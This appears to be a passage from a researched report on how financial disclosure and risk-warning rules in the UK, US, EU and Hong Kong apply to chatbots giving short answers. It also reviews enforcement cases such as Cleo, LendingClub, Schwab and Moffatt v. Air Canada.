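None of these warnings includes a loss rate. The short versions mostly keep the worst outcome, which varies by product, and drop the details. For long-term asset funds, which hold assets that are slow to sell, the FCA kept the warning that investors may have to wait to get their money back. A model told to "keep the main risk" would have to identify which risk that is.

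As with CFDs, a firm may use the short version only when an outside company's character limit is too small for the full one. In digital media, either version must carry a link reading "Take 2 mins to learn more", which opens a longer risk summary. The firm may change the link's wording if the character limit requires it, and may omit the link if the medium doesn't support one. It may not put part of the warning behind a click, which the FCA lists as a design fault along with small type, faded text and a position at the bottom of the promotion.

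The FCA requires more of firms as a customer gets closer to investing. Before a firm sends a new customer an offer they can accept directly, it must normally wait 24 hours and show a warning that includes the customer's name and the question "How would you feel if you lost the money you're about to invest?" The customer must then choose whether to leave or continue. A chatbot suits this kind of disclosure well because it can display the question and wait for an answer.

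### Loan advertisements on radio and television

For decades, US rules have allowed shorter disclosures in radio and television advertisements for loans. If a lender advertised the earlier $10,000 loan on the radio at "about $212 a month", mentioning the payment would normally require it to state the APR and the repayment terms too. Regulation Z lets the lender instead state the APR, say whether it can rise, and give a toll-free number for the rest. The CFPB suggests describing the number as "for details about credit costs and terms". If callers reach a recording, the option to hear the disclosures should come early in it.

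The radio advertisement can therefore leave the 60-month repayment period to the phone line, but it must state the 12.2% APR itself. An online advertisement can put even the APR in a linked table. Regulation Z is stricter on radio in this respect, perhaps because a listener has to remember a phone number and call it, while a reader only has to tap a link.

This alternative covers only television and radio. *Understanding Regulation Z's Advertising Requirements*, an article in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, also lists telephone solicitations as advertisements, but the alternative doesn't apply to them. A voice assistant that presents a loan offer unprompted is closer to a telephone solicitation than to a broadcast, so a lender shouldn't rely on the radio rule for it.

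Some retailers offer store credit that charges no interest if the customer clears the balance by a deadline, but charges it from the purchase date if any balance remains. That condition has to stay in the offer's wording. The CFPB's *§ 1026.16 Advertising* gives "no interest if paid in full within 6 months" as an acceptable way to advertise such an offer. The shorter "no interest for 6 months" omits the condition. A model could easily make that cut because the result still sounds like the same offer.

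The advertisement must also explain that interest runs from the purchase date if the customer misses the deadline. In written and online advertisements, this explanation must be close to the offer, such as in the same paragraph, and can't be in a footnote. The CFPB lets a banner advertisement that links to an application leave out the explanation, but the banner must still include "if paid in full".

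### When a link is enough

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising by most businesses but not by banks, has given the most general advice about links. Its staff issued guidance on online advertising in 2000 and revised it as *.com Disclosures* (2013). *.com Disclosures* advises advertisers to put a disclosure as close as possible to the claim that triggers it, and inside the advertisement whenever possible, even when space is short.

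If a disclosure doesn't fit in an ad, the advertiser may sometimes put it on a linked page. Barry Sookman's *How to avoid misleading disclosures in online advertising* (2013) reproduces the FTC's conditions, which include an obvious link and a label that conveys the importance and nature of the linked information. "Interest applies from the purchase date if you don't pay in full" would be a better label than "Terms". The FTC also considers whether the advertiser uses link styles consistently, where the link appears and how the linked page presents the disclosure, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Guidelines for Online Advertising*.

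The FTC expects advertisers to look at evidence such as how many people click. LexBlog's *FTC Updates Its Dot Com Disclosures with a Focus on Social Media* (2013) explains that if a platform has no room for a disclosure an advertisement needs, the advertiser should change the advertisement or not run it there.

This is staff guidance on how to comply with the law on deception, so breaking it isn't an offence in itself. It is also old, and in June 2022 the FTC asked for comments on revising it, which prompted a history of the guidance by the law firm Alston & Bird (2022). Advertising lawyers still use its tests. The *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025), a checklist from the law firm Venable, includes checks on whether a link's label explains what it leads to and whether it would be better not to make the claim in that medium.

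### Social media

The FCA's rules on promotions are the same for every medium. Its *Finalised guidance on financial promotions on social media* (2024) explains how to meet them in a post. The guidance replaced a 2015 version and created no new obligations, as the FCA's *FG24/1* (2024) confirms. Its central principle is that each promotion must be "standalone compliant", meaning it complies when read alone. A link may lead to supporting information but can't make up for an unbalanced post.

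Social media sites sometimes cut off a post and add a "see more" button. In one FCA example, this hides the prescribed warning in a post about peer-to-peer loans, which the FCA treats as a breach. Where the risk information has no prescribed wording, a firm may let the site hide some of it if there is no alternative and the visible part is still fair and balanced.

The FCA is more flexible about posts that play as a sequence, such as Instagram stories. It judges the sequence as a whole, considering the number of frames and where the risk information appears. But for high-risk investments, it expects the prescribed warning on every frame that promotes the investment.

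The FCA considers restricted-space media unlikely to be suitable for promoting debt solutions because debt counselling is too complex. A firm can still use these media to advertise its name and the type of service it offers, and to direct people to a format with more space.

FINRA dealt with social media mainly through rules on supervision. In 2010 guidance, it distinguished static content, such as a profile page, from posts in a live discussion. A principal must approve static content before it is posted, while a firm can supervise live posts much like correspondence. FINRA later wrote an exemption for online interactive forums into Rule 2210. The exemption changes only who checks a post and when, so even a very short post must still be fair and balanced.

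### Which facts must come first

These rules mostly put the fact most likely to change the customer's view of a claim in the first message, beside that claim. That fact is the loss rate for a CFD, the APR for a loan advertised on the radio, and the condition attached to a no-interest offer. An explanation of how the product works and a full repayment schedule can usually come later. The main exception is the linked table for online loan advertisements.

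Regulators haven't generally accepted a lack of space as an excuse for a misleading message. If a format is too small to include the fact that keeps a claim from misleading, the firm must drop the claim or use another format.

### How far the rules carry over to chat

The short warnings are hard to apply to chatbots because they depend on a character limit set by someone else. A chat window in a bank's own app has no such limit, and a bank that instructs its chatbot to answer in two sentences is setting the limit itself. A CFD provider that runs its assistant on its own website must therefore show all 53 words on the screen. The seven-word warning is easier to justify for an assistant that works by text message, although a phone network may not count as a "third party marketing provider".

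Firms may not be able to use even the 12-word warning on unlisted shares in some chats. For real-time promotions, the FCA requires the full warning and normally a written risk summary. UK law treats phone calls and other interactive dialogue as real time, but usually not messages that leave a record and need no immediate reply. A text chat fits parts of both descriptions, while a voice assistant is closer to a phone call.

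Unlike a radio advertisement or a banner, a chatbot can send a second message immediately. If "The fund has returned 8% a year" appears and "You could get back less than you put in" follows a second later, the customer doesn't have to click anything, which makes this better than a link. The FCA's approach to Instagram stories suggests that it might judge the two messages together. The FCA's *Risk warnings for mainstream investments*, which it published to accompany an industry review of April 2026, gives this some support. It says firms don't have to repeat a generic warning on every page of a customer's journey, as long as customers see the right information at the right time.

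The FCA still requires each promotion to comply when read alone, so the outcome depends on whether the two messages count as one promotion. They arrive a second apart in the same window, like the frames of a social media story, so two consecutive messages about an ordinary fund are probably acceptable in the UK if both stay in view. The case for using two messages is weaker for a prescribed warning, and weaker still for US store credit, where the test the CFPB accepts is whether both statements are in the same paragraph. Putting both sentences in one message avoids the question.

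Rules about layout carry over well to chatbots, because the firm controls the window around the model's messages and can fix a warning at the top that stays visible as they scroll. ESMA (2018) asked for a display that a customer is unlikely to miss, and a fixed bar can meet that test whatever the model writes. This works well for a firm that sells only CFDs. On a platform that also offers savings accounts and pensions, a permanent CFD warning would be irrelevant to most conversations, so the software has to recognise when the subject changes.

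A chatbot's changing wording is a harder problem. A firm can check a banner once, including its link label and its distance from the claim, and then reuse it. A chatbot may put the claim in a different place in each answer, or make a claim that nobody expected. It may also state a loss rate from its training data, which could be several quarters out of date. The required warning also varies, because the FCA makes firms omit "you are unlikely to be protected if something goes wrong" where a compensation claim might be possible. A model can't reliably infer this from the conversation.

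A chat window almost always has room for a disclosure, so a firm can rarely use lack of space as a defence. But a strict limit on answer length creates the same problems as a small format. A firm that promotes debt solutions through an assistant limited to two-sentence answers has recreated the kind of medium the FCA considers unsuitable for such promotions. The firm should lift the limit for those conversations or pass the customer to an adviser.

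## What regulators have said about financial chatbots

Since 2023, financial regulators have also written about chatbots and generative AI directly. Almost all of this material is guidance (reports, published answers, statements and speeches) that explains how existing rules apply and adds very few new ones. The regulators agree that a firm is responsible for its chatbot's answers, and most expect firms to test them. None has made a rule about how long an answer should be or what a chatbot may leave out when a customer asks for a one-line answer.

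### The CFPB's report and its withdrawn opinion

The CFPB's June 2023 report is still the US document that deals most directly with bank chatbots. It warns that firms may be liable when a chatbot breaks consumer financial law. That liability comes from the laws themselves, and a footnote explains that the report imposes no obligations and isn't an interpretation of any statute or regulation.

The report is mostly about customers who can't get a problem solved or reach a person, and it contains no guidance on how far a bank can shorten an answer. The closest it comes is a remark that customers rightly expect "timely, straightforward answers", whatever technology the bank uses. The answer "About $212 a month" fits that description but leaves out a $500 fee.

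In October 2023 the CFPB issued an advisory opinion on a section of the Dodd-Frank Act about customers' requests for information. That section requires banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets to respond in good time when customers ask about their own accounts. The CFPB interpreted it to mean that these institutions may not unreasonably obstruct such requests, for example by making a customer deal with a chatbot that doesn't understand the request or answer it adequately. Under that interpretation, a customer who asked three times which fees made up last month's $45 in charges, and got only the total each time, might have had a complaint under the Act.

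The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with other guidance documents. The section of the Act is still in force, so large banks must still answer such requests, but the CFPB has no current guidance on when a chatbot obstructs those requests.

The CFPB's chatbot report never had legal force, so moving it to the agency's archive did not change its legal status. It is still a useful record of what was going wrong with bank chatbots in 2023, when most were scripted, but it is weak evidence of what the agency would pursue today.

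### FINRA's answers and its 2026 report

FINRA addressed chatbots in May 2024, when it added guidance on AI to its published answers about Rule 2210. It confirmed that the rule's usual categories and content standards apply to a chatbot's messages, and that the broker is responsible for them. Brokers must also keep their business communications, including chats, generally for three years.

These answers interpret binding rules, so they carry more weight than FINRA's annual oversight report. The report's 2026 edition, the first with a section on generative AI, creates no new requirements or interpretations, and FINRA tells readers not to infer that the practices it describes are required.

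FINRA suggests testing a model for accuracy and reliability before using it, then monitoring and logging its prompts and outputs, and recording which version was in use and when. Some of these practices would help a broker find missing disclosures. If a broker's assistant stops stating the risk of loss, the broker can see the omission in the outputs but needs the other records to look for the cause. It can check the version log to see whether the model changed at that point, and the prompts to see whether customers had started asking for shorter answers or a colleague had edited the system prompt.

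A broker that keeps no version log doesn't break a rule merely by that omission. One that deletes the chats probably does.

### The European Union and Hong Kong

ESMA published a statement on AI in retail investment services on 30 May 2024. It reminds firms that their duties under MiFID II apply when they use AI, including the duty to act in the client's best interest. It covers tools that a firm buys and public chatbots that staff use without management's approval. ESMA expects senior management to understand how the firm uses AI, and it expects firms to test their systems, with particular care where a system supports investment advice. Firms should also tell clients when they are dealing with an AI.

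ESMA asks firms to keep more extensive records than FINRA does, covering data sources, algorithms, how the system reaches decisions, any changes over time and related complaints. ESMA doesn't mention system prompts, but changing "answer fully" to "answer in no more than two sentences" changes how the system works and can affect the disclosures in every later answer. A firm that takes ESMA's statement seriously should record the edit and rerun its tests.

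In March 2025 ESMA warned consumers that public AI tools can be wrong and aren't authorised or supervised as investment advisers. Its 2024 statement remains its main guidance to firms.

EU legislators made the binding change in a 2023 directive on financial contracts concluded at a distance, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026. Under the directive, a consumer dealing with a firm through an online tool such as a chatbot can ask for a person before signing, and the firm must explain the product adequately. The directive mainly fills gaps, so where another EU law has its own rules on explanations, as the Consumer Credit Directive does, that law applies instead. Access to a person does much less for a customer who reads "8% a year" and has no further questions than for one who knows that something is missing from the answer.

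Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) went further than any of these authorities in a November 2024 circular. The SFC treats using a language model to produce investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk, and expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it goes to the client. This would rule out most live chatbots that give advice. The firm must also tell clients prominently that they are dealing with an AI and that its output may be inaccurate.

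A check for factual accuracy might miss an omitted risk warning, since "The fund has returned 8% a year" could pass it. The SFC also expects firms to test whether output holds up when the wording of a prompt changes. This test is more promising, because a firm could add "in one line" to a question and check whether the answer still includes the risk warning.

### The Mills Review

The UK has published the most on the subject in 2026. The review by Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, appeared on 6 July and drew on 140 written submissions. It is advice to the FCA's board, so it does not bind the regulator or firms.

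Mills concludes that the regulatory framework "remains sound". The two parts that matter most for a chatbot are the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their areas of a firm. Respondents didn't ask for changes to the framework, and no firm argued against the accountability model, but they wanted to know how to apply the Duty and the Regime to AI. Mills agrees that the Regime still applies, but expects responsibility to become harder to trace as models change and firms depend more on outside suppliers. If a supplier's update shortens the answers of a bank's chatbot and removes the risk warnings, an executive at the bank is still accountable, even though nobody at the bank made the change.

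The Mills review discusses consumer understanding mostly in terms of AI acting on people's behalf. It lists five roles for the human, ordered by how much the AI does: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator uses AI as a tool, while an observer only watches the results. An assistant that compares two funds and leaves the choice to the customer belongs at the consultant stage. The review treats accuracy and reliance as early questions, which give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress as AI takes on more.

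That ordering is reasonable for a review that looks ahead to 2030. It also means that incomplete answers, the most common way today's assistants mislead people, get less attention than agents that few people use yet. None of the seven recommendations covers how complete or long an answer should be.

### The FCA's response

The FCA had already decided to rely on existing frameworks, and it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI. When the review came out, FCA chair Ashley Alder said that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had helped the FCA keep pace.

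The FCA responded more fully on 19 October, with a speech and the long-promised paper on good and poor practice. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), Rusu said the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. She also wanted major incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near misses. An update that removed the risk sentence from ten thousand answers would seem to belong in such a report, even if the service never went down.

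The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from supervision, talks with industry and the FCA's own testing schemes for firms. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the paper's three main areas as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The examples add no requirements. EconoTimes reports that they confirm that firms remain responsible for AI services they buy from others, and that they cover testing results across different groups of customers.

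Testing disclosures separately for each customer group could be useful. Customers who write in short, informal sentences may get short, informal answers, and if these contain fewer risk warnings, an average across all customers would not show the difference. People who ask for simpler language because they find financial terms difficult might also get fewer warnings, and the FCA may well regard them as vulnerable.

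The FCA surveyed 38 firms in September 2025 as part of its work on the consumer understanding outcome. FIN's *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome* lists testing communications before and after launch among the good practices the FCA found. The FCA expects the effort to be in proportion to the size of the firm. Unlike the text of a leaflet, a chatbot's answers don't exist until customers ask questions, so a test before launch can cover only samples, and firms have to rely more on checks after launch.

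The FCA published again on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026), written for the insurance trade, highlights the demand that firms communicate transparently. These expectations concern agents, but a firm could hardly argue that it owes customers less transparency when its assistant only answers questions.

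Record-keeping rules are less clear in the UK than in the US. The FCA's handbook requires investment firms to keep an adequate record of their promotions, but exempts those made in a phone call or "other interactive dialogue". A firm might claim that exemption for a live chat, but it would gain little, because without the chat records it couldn't show that customers understood its answers. For telemarketing campaigns, the handbook also requires firms to keep copies of the scripts. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a script is its system prompt, which a firm can store at almost no cost.

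### How the authorities compare

The table leaves out the Mills Review, because it advises the FCA and doesn't ask anything of firms directly.

| Document | Legal force | Who answers for the output | Testing | Records | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB report, 2023 | None | The firm, under existing law | No standard for testing answers | No standard | Only "straightforward" |
| FINRA answers, 2024, and oversight report, 2026 | The answers interpret binding rules; the report adds none | The broker | Suggested | Chats required; prompt and version logs suggested | Not addressed |
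| ESMA statement, 2024 | Guidance on binding rules | The firm and its management | Expected | Expected, including changes to the system | Not addressed |
| SFC circular, 2024 | Guidance the SFC expects firms to follow | The licensed firm | Expected, including changes of wording | Existing rules apply | Not addressed |
| FCA practice paper, 2026 | Examples only | The firm, including for bought-in AI | Covered, by customer group | Existing rules apply | Not one of its three areas |

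Regulators agree that a bank is responsible for its chatbot's answers, so it can't excuse a missing warning by blaming the model's developer. It may still be able to recover money from the developer under their contract.

Regulators have said nothing about how long answers should be, but firms still aren't free to choose any length they like. A regulator can act on a misleading answer without deciding whether a two-sentence limit caused it. However, a firm could follow every expectation in the table and never compare its assistant's answers with and without the length instruction, because no authority has asked it to.

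### Whether to regulate general-purpose assistants

A missing risk warning can break the FCA's rules on an investment platform but usually not in ChatGPT, because general-purpose chatbots are outside the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need FCA authorisation from those that don't. The FCA says a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. The Mills Review finds this activity-based approach broadly sound and sees general-purpose AI as the main source of pressure on it, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The review recommends that the FCA examine the scale, nature and impact of these models within three to six months, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. Counted from publication, the six months end in early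 January 2027.

One argument for extending the rules to general assistants is that the harm is the same whoever gives the answer, and users of general assistants have fewer ways to get money back. Another is that people misunderstand what is regulated. In an FCA survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. The current rules could also affect competition. If the platform must add risk warnings and ChatGPT needn't, ChatGPT's answers will be shorter and may seem more confident, and customers who prefer them would be moving to an assistant that doesn't have to warn them.

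However, general-purpose assistants reach people whom regulated advice doesn't. Mills puts the share of UK consumers who use traditional advice at 9%. If every money question exposed a developer to financial regulation, the cheapest response might be to refuse the questions, and a person with £5,000 and no adviser would lose help that is often good. Regulation would also be difficult in practice because the same assistant helps with recipes and homework, and nobody can tell in advance which conversations will lead to a financial recommendation.

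For now, the FCA has asked for disclaimers. EconoTimes reports that Rusu called on providers of general-purpose tools to put "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but set no deadline. This is the FCA's most specific request about caveats in AI answers, and it is addressed to companies the FCA doesn't regulate, which may decline it. Such a disclaimer would correct the mistake in the survey, but like "this is not financial advice", it wouldn't describe any risk.

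The regulatory perimeter may matter more as assistants start to act. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA's main concern in November was agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some of these products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. An assistant that buys a fund could therefore be regulated while one that only recommends it is not, even if both omit the same warning.

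Mills also proposes a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability. A service with nothing to sell would have less reason to leave out a warning. Its designers would still have to decide how much to include in a short answer, and it would need to attract people who already have ChatGPT on their phones.

The case for regulating general-purpose assistants is good when they recommend a specific product, or when a provider pays for the recommendation. It is much weaker when they explain what a pension is or how interest compounds. The same conversation can include both recommendations and explanations, so the FCA would need a test that software can apply as the conversation happens.

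### Existing rules or specific ones

The strongest argument for relying on existing rules is that models change quickly. Mills counts more than 20 frontier models released between late 2025 and July 2026. A rule written for one of them could be out of date before firms had finished complying with it. Broad duties don't have this problem. The requirement that communications be fair, clear and not misleading applies whether a clerk, a script or a language model wrote them.

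Broad duties can also leave firms unsure what to do. LawFuel reports that firms have found it hard to apply the existing framework to new uses of AI, and early in 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. According to Slaughter and May, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still sufficient. Guidance can fill some of the gaps, but an agency can withdraw it quickly, as the CFPB did with its advisory opinion.

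In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors, which could have included chatbots. The Commission doubted that disclosing these conflicts would protect investors enough when software interacts with them so often and so quickly. Critics objected that the rule defined the technology broadly enough to cover a spreadsheet. The Commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

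The industry is divided about how much detail it wants from regulators. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from a trade body for UK financial services, records that some members would welcome non-binding examples for particular situations, while others worry that the examples would become rules in practice. That worry is fair, since supervisors tend to ask why a firm departed from a published example.

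Worked examples from regulators look like the best option for short answers, because the open questions are narrow. Firms already know, without a new law, that a chatbot mustn't mislead. They are less sure whether two messages sent a second apart count as one promotion, whether synthetic speech counts as an oral answer under Regulation Z, and whether a customer's request for a one-line answer changes what the firm must say. The FCA has already answered similar questions for social media, using mock-ups of posts cut short by a "see more" button. It could do the same for chatbots with a page of sample chats. Until a regulator does, cautious firms are likely either to attach every warning to every answer or to make their assistants so vague that no disclosure duty applies.

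## Enforcement cases, complaints and audits

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have penalised a financial firm because its chatbot left out a required disclosure. Supervisors resolve many problems with firms privately, so some cases may never have become public. The most similar public cases involve advertisements, sign-up screens, influencers' posts and an airline's chatbot. In most of them, a firm made a short, attractive claim and left out or hid a fact that would have changed how customers understood it.

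### Cleo's cash advances

Cleo AI runs a personal finance app with a chatbot and offers small cash advances to its subscribers. In March 2025 the FTC accused the company of deceiving subscribers about how much money they could get and how soon.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), Cleo advertised advances of up to $250, "today" or "instantly". Among customers of its $5.99-a-month plan who received an advance, only 0.3% got $250 and most got less than $45. Cleo capped a first advance at $100. Getting the money "today" cost another $3.99 to $9.99, and it still might not arrive until the next day. One customer complained of paying both the subscription and a $3.99 fee, which together came to about 40% of the $25 advance.

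Some versions of the sign-up screen gave the range of amounts and mentioned the fee in small, pale type at the bottom, while others left these lines out. The FTC alleged that the fee footnote couldn't correct the impression the advertisements had created. The agency relied on the general ban on deceptive practices and on a 2010 law about online subscriptions, which requires sellers to disclose all material terms clearly before they take a customer's billing details.

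Cleo agreed to pay $17 million, which the FTC planned to use for refunds. The proposed order bars the company from misleading customers about amounts or fees. Cleo's compliance obligations last ten years, according to *Cleo AI paid $17M to settle allegations it deceived customers* (Appel, 2026).

According to the FTC's complaint, a Cleo employee pointed out in March 2021 that the company's auto-replies still promised same-day delivery for $3.99, and asked whether this was incorrect because delivery could take 24 hours. The auto-replies disclosed the fee but misstated the delivery time. The FTC cited the exchange as a sign that staff had noticed the problem, but didn't charge the auto-replies as a separate violation.

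A chatbot that answered "Yes, up to $250 today" would repeat the advertised claim, and the words "up to" probably wouldn't protect the firm. Cleo's software calculated each customer's advance before asking for payment, but Cleo withheld the figure. An assistant with access to it could give a better answer that is just as short, such as "You can get $40, within 24 hours for $3.99."

The case would be harder to prove against a company that used a chatbot. The FTC could point to advertisements and screens that large numbers of customers had all seen, but because a chatbot's answers can vary, it would need the chat records to show how many customers had received a misleading one.

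### LendingClub's hidden fee

The online lender LendingClub charged a fee much like the one in the earlier $10,000 loan example. The FTC's *First Amended Complaint* (2018) reproduces one of its offer pages, which showed a $10,000 loan with 36 payments of $329.24, an interest rate of 11.39% and an APR of 14.98%. The promise "No hidden fees" appeared below these figures, with a drawing of a smiling masked bandit.

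LendingClub deducted an upfront fee, averaging about 5% of the loan, before paying out the money. The gap between the two rates in the example implies a fee of about $500, so the customer would have received about $9,500. The page showed the fee only to customers who clicked a small question mark beside "APR", and it appeared there after an explanation of what an APR is. Customers could continue the application without clicking.

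LendingClub's compliance staff had warned that the way it presented its loan fee could mislead people. In a 2014 redesign, the company made its "no hidden fees" promise more prominent and the question mark icon that revealed the fee less prominent. It settled with the FTC in 2021 for $18 million. The FTC says the settlement also requires the company to clearly disclose the fee and the total amount the borrower will receive.

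This case weakens the argument that a correct APR is enough. LendingClub's page gave the payment, the number of payments and the APR, the same facts as in "About $212 a month for 60 months, 12.2% APR", and the FTC still sued for deception. The "no hidden fees" promise made LendingClub's position much worse. A chatbot that doesn't make such a promise is safer, but one that draws on a lender's marketing pages could easily repeat the promise. A cautious lender would add "You'd receive $9,500" to the answer.

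Regulation Z lets an online loan advertisement put its terms in a linked table. But if a chatbot makes a claim beside a "Learn more" link, and the linked page contradicts that claim, the link would have much the same fault as LendingClub's question mark.

The FTC also objected to messages such as "Great news! Investors have backed your loan 100%!" because applicants still faced a second credit review, which many couldn't pass (FTC, 2018). The court found that LendingClub had falsely told applicants their loans were "on the way", while the fee allegation ended in the settlement. The clearest ruling in the case is therefore about leaving out a condition. An assistant could make the same mistake by shortening "You've passed the first check, and a second one is still to come" to "Your loan is on its way".

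### Investment platforms

In June 2022 three Charles Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a robo-adviser, a service that uses an algorithm to invest customers' money. Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory fee, but the portfolios held a substantial share of customers' money in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. Schwab's own analysis showed that the cash would reduce customers' returns in most market conditions, and Schwab left this out of its disclosures for more than three years. The SEC relied on the antifraud provisions of the Investment Advisers Act. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings.

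If a customer asks what such a service costs, a chatbot might answer "There's no advisory fee", which is true but leaves out both an indirect cost and a conflict of interest. In Schwab's case, the formal documents also lacked this information, so a chatbot that summarised them perfectly would still have misled customers, and a test that compared its answers with the documents would have found no errors.

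In August 2023, the SEC brought a case against Titan, an investment app that had advertised an "annualized" return of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan didn't explain that the figure assumed the strategy's returns from its first three weeks would continue for a whole year. A gain of about 21% in three weeks, compounded for a year, produces a number of that size. Titan paid just over $1 million in a settlement that also covered other violations, and the SEC relied partly on its marketing rule for investment advisers. If a customer asked a chatbot for the yearly return of a fund launched last month, the language model might annualize a few weeks of data without anyone at the firm asking it to, and leave out the assumption in a short answer.

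In March 2024 FINRA fined the broker M1 Finance $850,000 over social media posts by influencers the firm had paid to promote it. FINRA found that the posts weren't fair and balanced, and that M1 had neither approved them beforehand nor kept copies. About 1,700 influencers took part in the programme.

M1 was responsible for promotional wording that its staff hadn't written or checked, and a broker whose chatbot promotes a product is in a similar position. The duty to keep records applies in full to the chatbot's messages, but the duty to approve content in advance may not apply, because a reply to one customer may count as correspondence.

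### Two cases about chatbots

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is the best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline didn't allow claims after travel and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, an argument the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

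The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another wasn't.

A bank that relied on a linked page to correct a wrong chat answer could expect the same response as Air Canada, although the decision doesn't bind other courts. The decision helps less with omissions, because Air Canada's chatbot made a false statement, whereas an answer such as "The fund has returned 8% a year" may be true even without a risk warning. A half-truth can also be a misrepresentation in common-law countries, but the customer would have to show that the missing warning made the answer misleading and that they relied on the answer. They would also need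 evidence of what the chatbot wrote. Moffatt, the Air Canada customer, had a screenshot, but people have little reason to take one when an answer looks complete.

In cases outside finance, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated whether DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI warned users clearly enough that chatbots can produce inaccurate or misleading content. It closed the cases in April 2026 without finding an infringement, after the companies agreed to put permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows and clearer information on their sign-up pages. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing such errors. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, it agreed to translate its terms into Italian as well.

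The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies paid nothing but had 120 days to comply before they could be fined. The authority applied the law on unfair commercial practices. According to PPC Land, it treated the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even when the service is free. That reasoning would probably cover a bank's free assistant too.

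The Italian remedy suits a warning that is true of every answer, such as "this chatbot can make mistakes". It wouldn't work for a warning about a fund's risk of loss, because EU rules require a firm to present that risk prominently whenever it mentions a benefit.

| Case | Short claim | Missing or buried fact | Legal ground | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo, 2025 | Up to $250 "today" | Typical amount, fee and delay | Deception; online subscription law | $17 million |
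| LendingClub, 2021 | "No hidden fees" | Upfront fee of about 5% | Deception | $18 million, which also settled other charges |
| Schwab, 2022 | No advisory fee | Lower returns from holding cash | Antifraud rules for advisers | $187 million |
| Titan, 2023 | Annualised return of up to 2,700% | Based on three weeks | SEC marketing rule, among others | About $1 million, which also settled other charges |
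| M1 Finance, 2024 | Influencers' promotions | Balance, approval and records | FINRA rules | $850,000 |
| Air Canada, 2024 | Claim the discount within 90 days | No claims after travel | Negligent misrepresentation | About C$812 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI, 2026 | None in particular | Clear warning about invented content | Unfair commercial practices | None |

The sums in these cases are a poor guide to what a missing chatbot warning would cost a firm, because they depend mainly on how many customers a practice affected, how much those customers lost and how much the firm earned from it. A single bad answer might cost a firm about as much as Air Canada paid. If a system prompt made a chatbot omit the same fee for a million borrowers, the case would be more like LendingClub's.

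### What customers complain about

The CFPB's 2023 chatbot report quotes eight complaints, dated from June 2020 to January 2023. One cardholder, whose payment was due that day, repeatedly failed to get help from a virtual assistant and expected a late fee. Another person's chat window stayed on the typing screen and accepted no text. A third was told twice that the bank would open a dispute, but it never appeared in the account. None of the eight complaints mentions a missing warning about fees or risks.

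The CFPB chose these complaints as illustrations and didn't say how many it had read, so the complaints can't show how common any problem is. Some may not be about chatbots. The customer with the missing dispute describes three "agents", who could have been people.

The complaints in the LendingClub case are more relevant because they concern missing information. These customers found out about the fee because they received less money than they expected. The company's training materials listed "I didn't receive the full loan amount" as one of the two main complaints staff should expect after a payout. One borrower who applied for $15,000 to pay for a move received $14,000, which wasn't enough.

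Customers notice an unexpected charge sooner than a missing risk warning. A customer who reads "8% a year" and buys the fund won't notice the omission if the fund rises, and may blame the market if it falls. Someone who chooses a loan at $212 a month over one at $217 may never learn that the second was cheaper overall. Complaints therefore reveal unexpected charges much better than they reveal missing warnings or poor comparisons.

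Suppose two investment platforms each give 100,000 answers that require a risk warning. One omits the warning from 1,000 answers (1%) and the other from 15,000 (15%). If markets rise that year, both may receive no complaints about the missing warnings.

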